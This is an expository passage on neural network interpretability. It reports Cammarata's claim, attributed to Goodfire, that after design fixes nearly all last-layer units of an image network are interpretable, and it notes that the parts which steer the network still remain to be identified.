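The change of priorities is evidence about how difficult a complete explanation is, and researchers disagree even about that. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* presents an informal working hypothesis from the company Goodfire that networks are much easier to read than most researchers believed. Researchers had found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of an early image-recognition network, and the usual explanation was that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata blames faults in that network's design, and reports that after ordinary improvements 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata also thinks people can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of weights.

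If this holds up, investigators will have a much better list of parts. They will still have to determine which parts steer the network, as they did with the cheese channels, and whether those parts represent an outcome or only help the network reach one.
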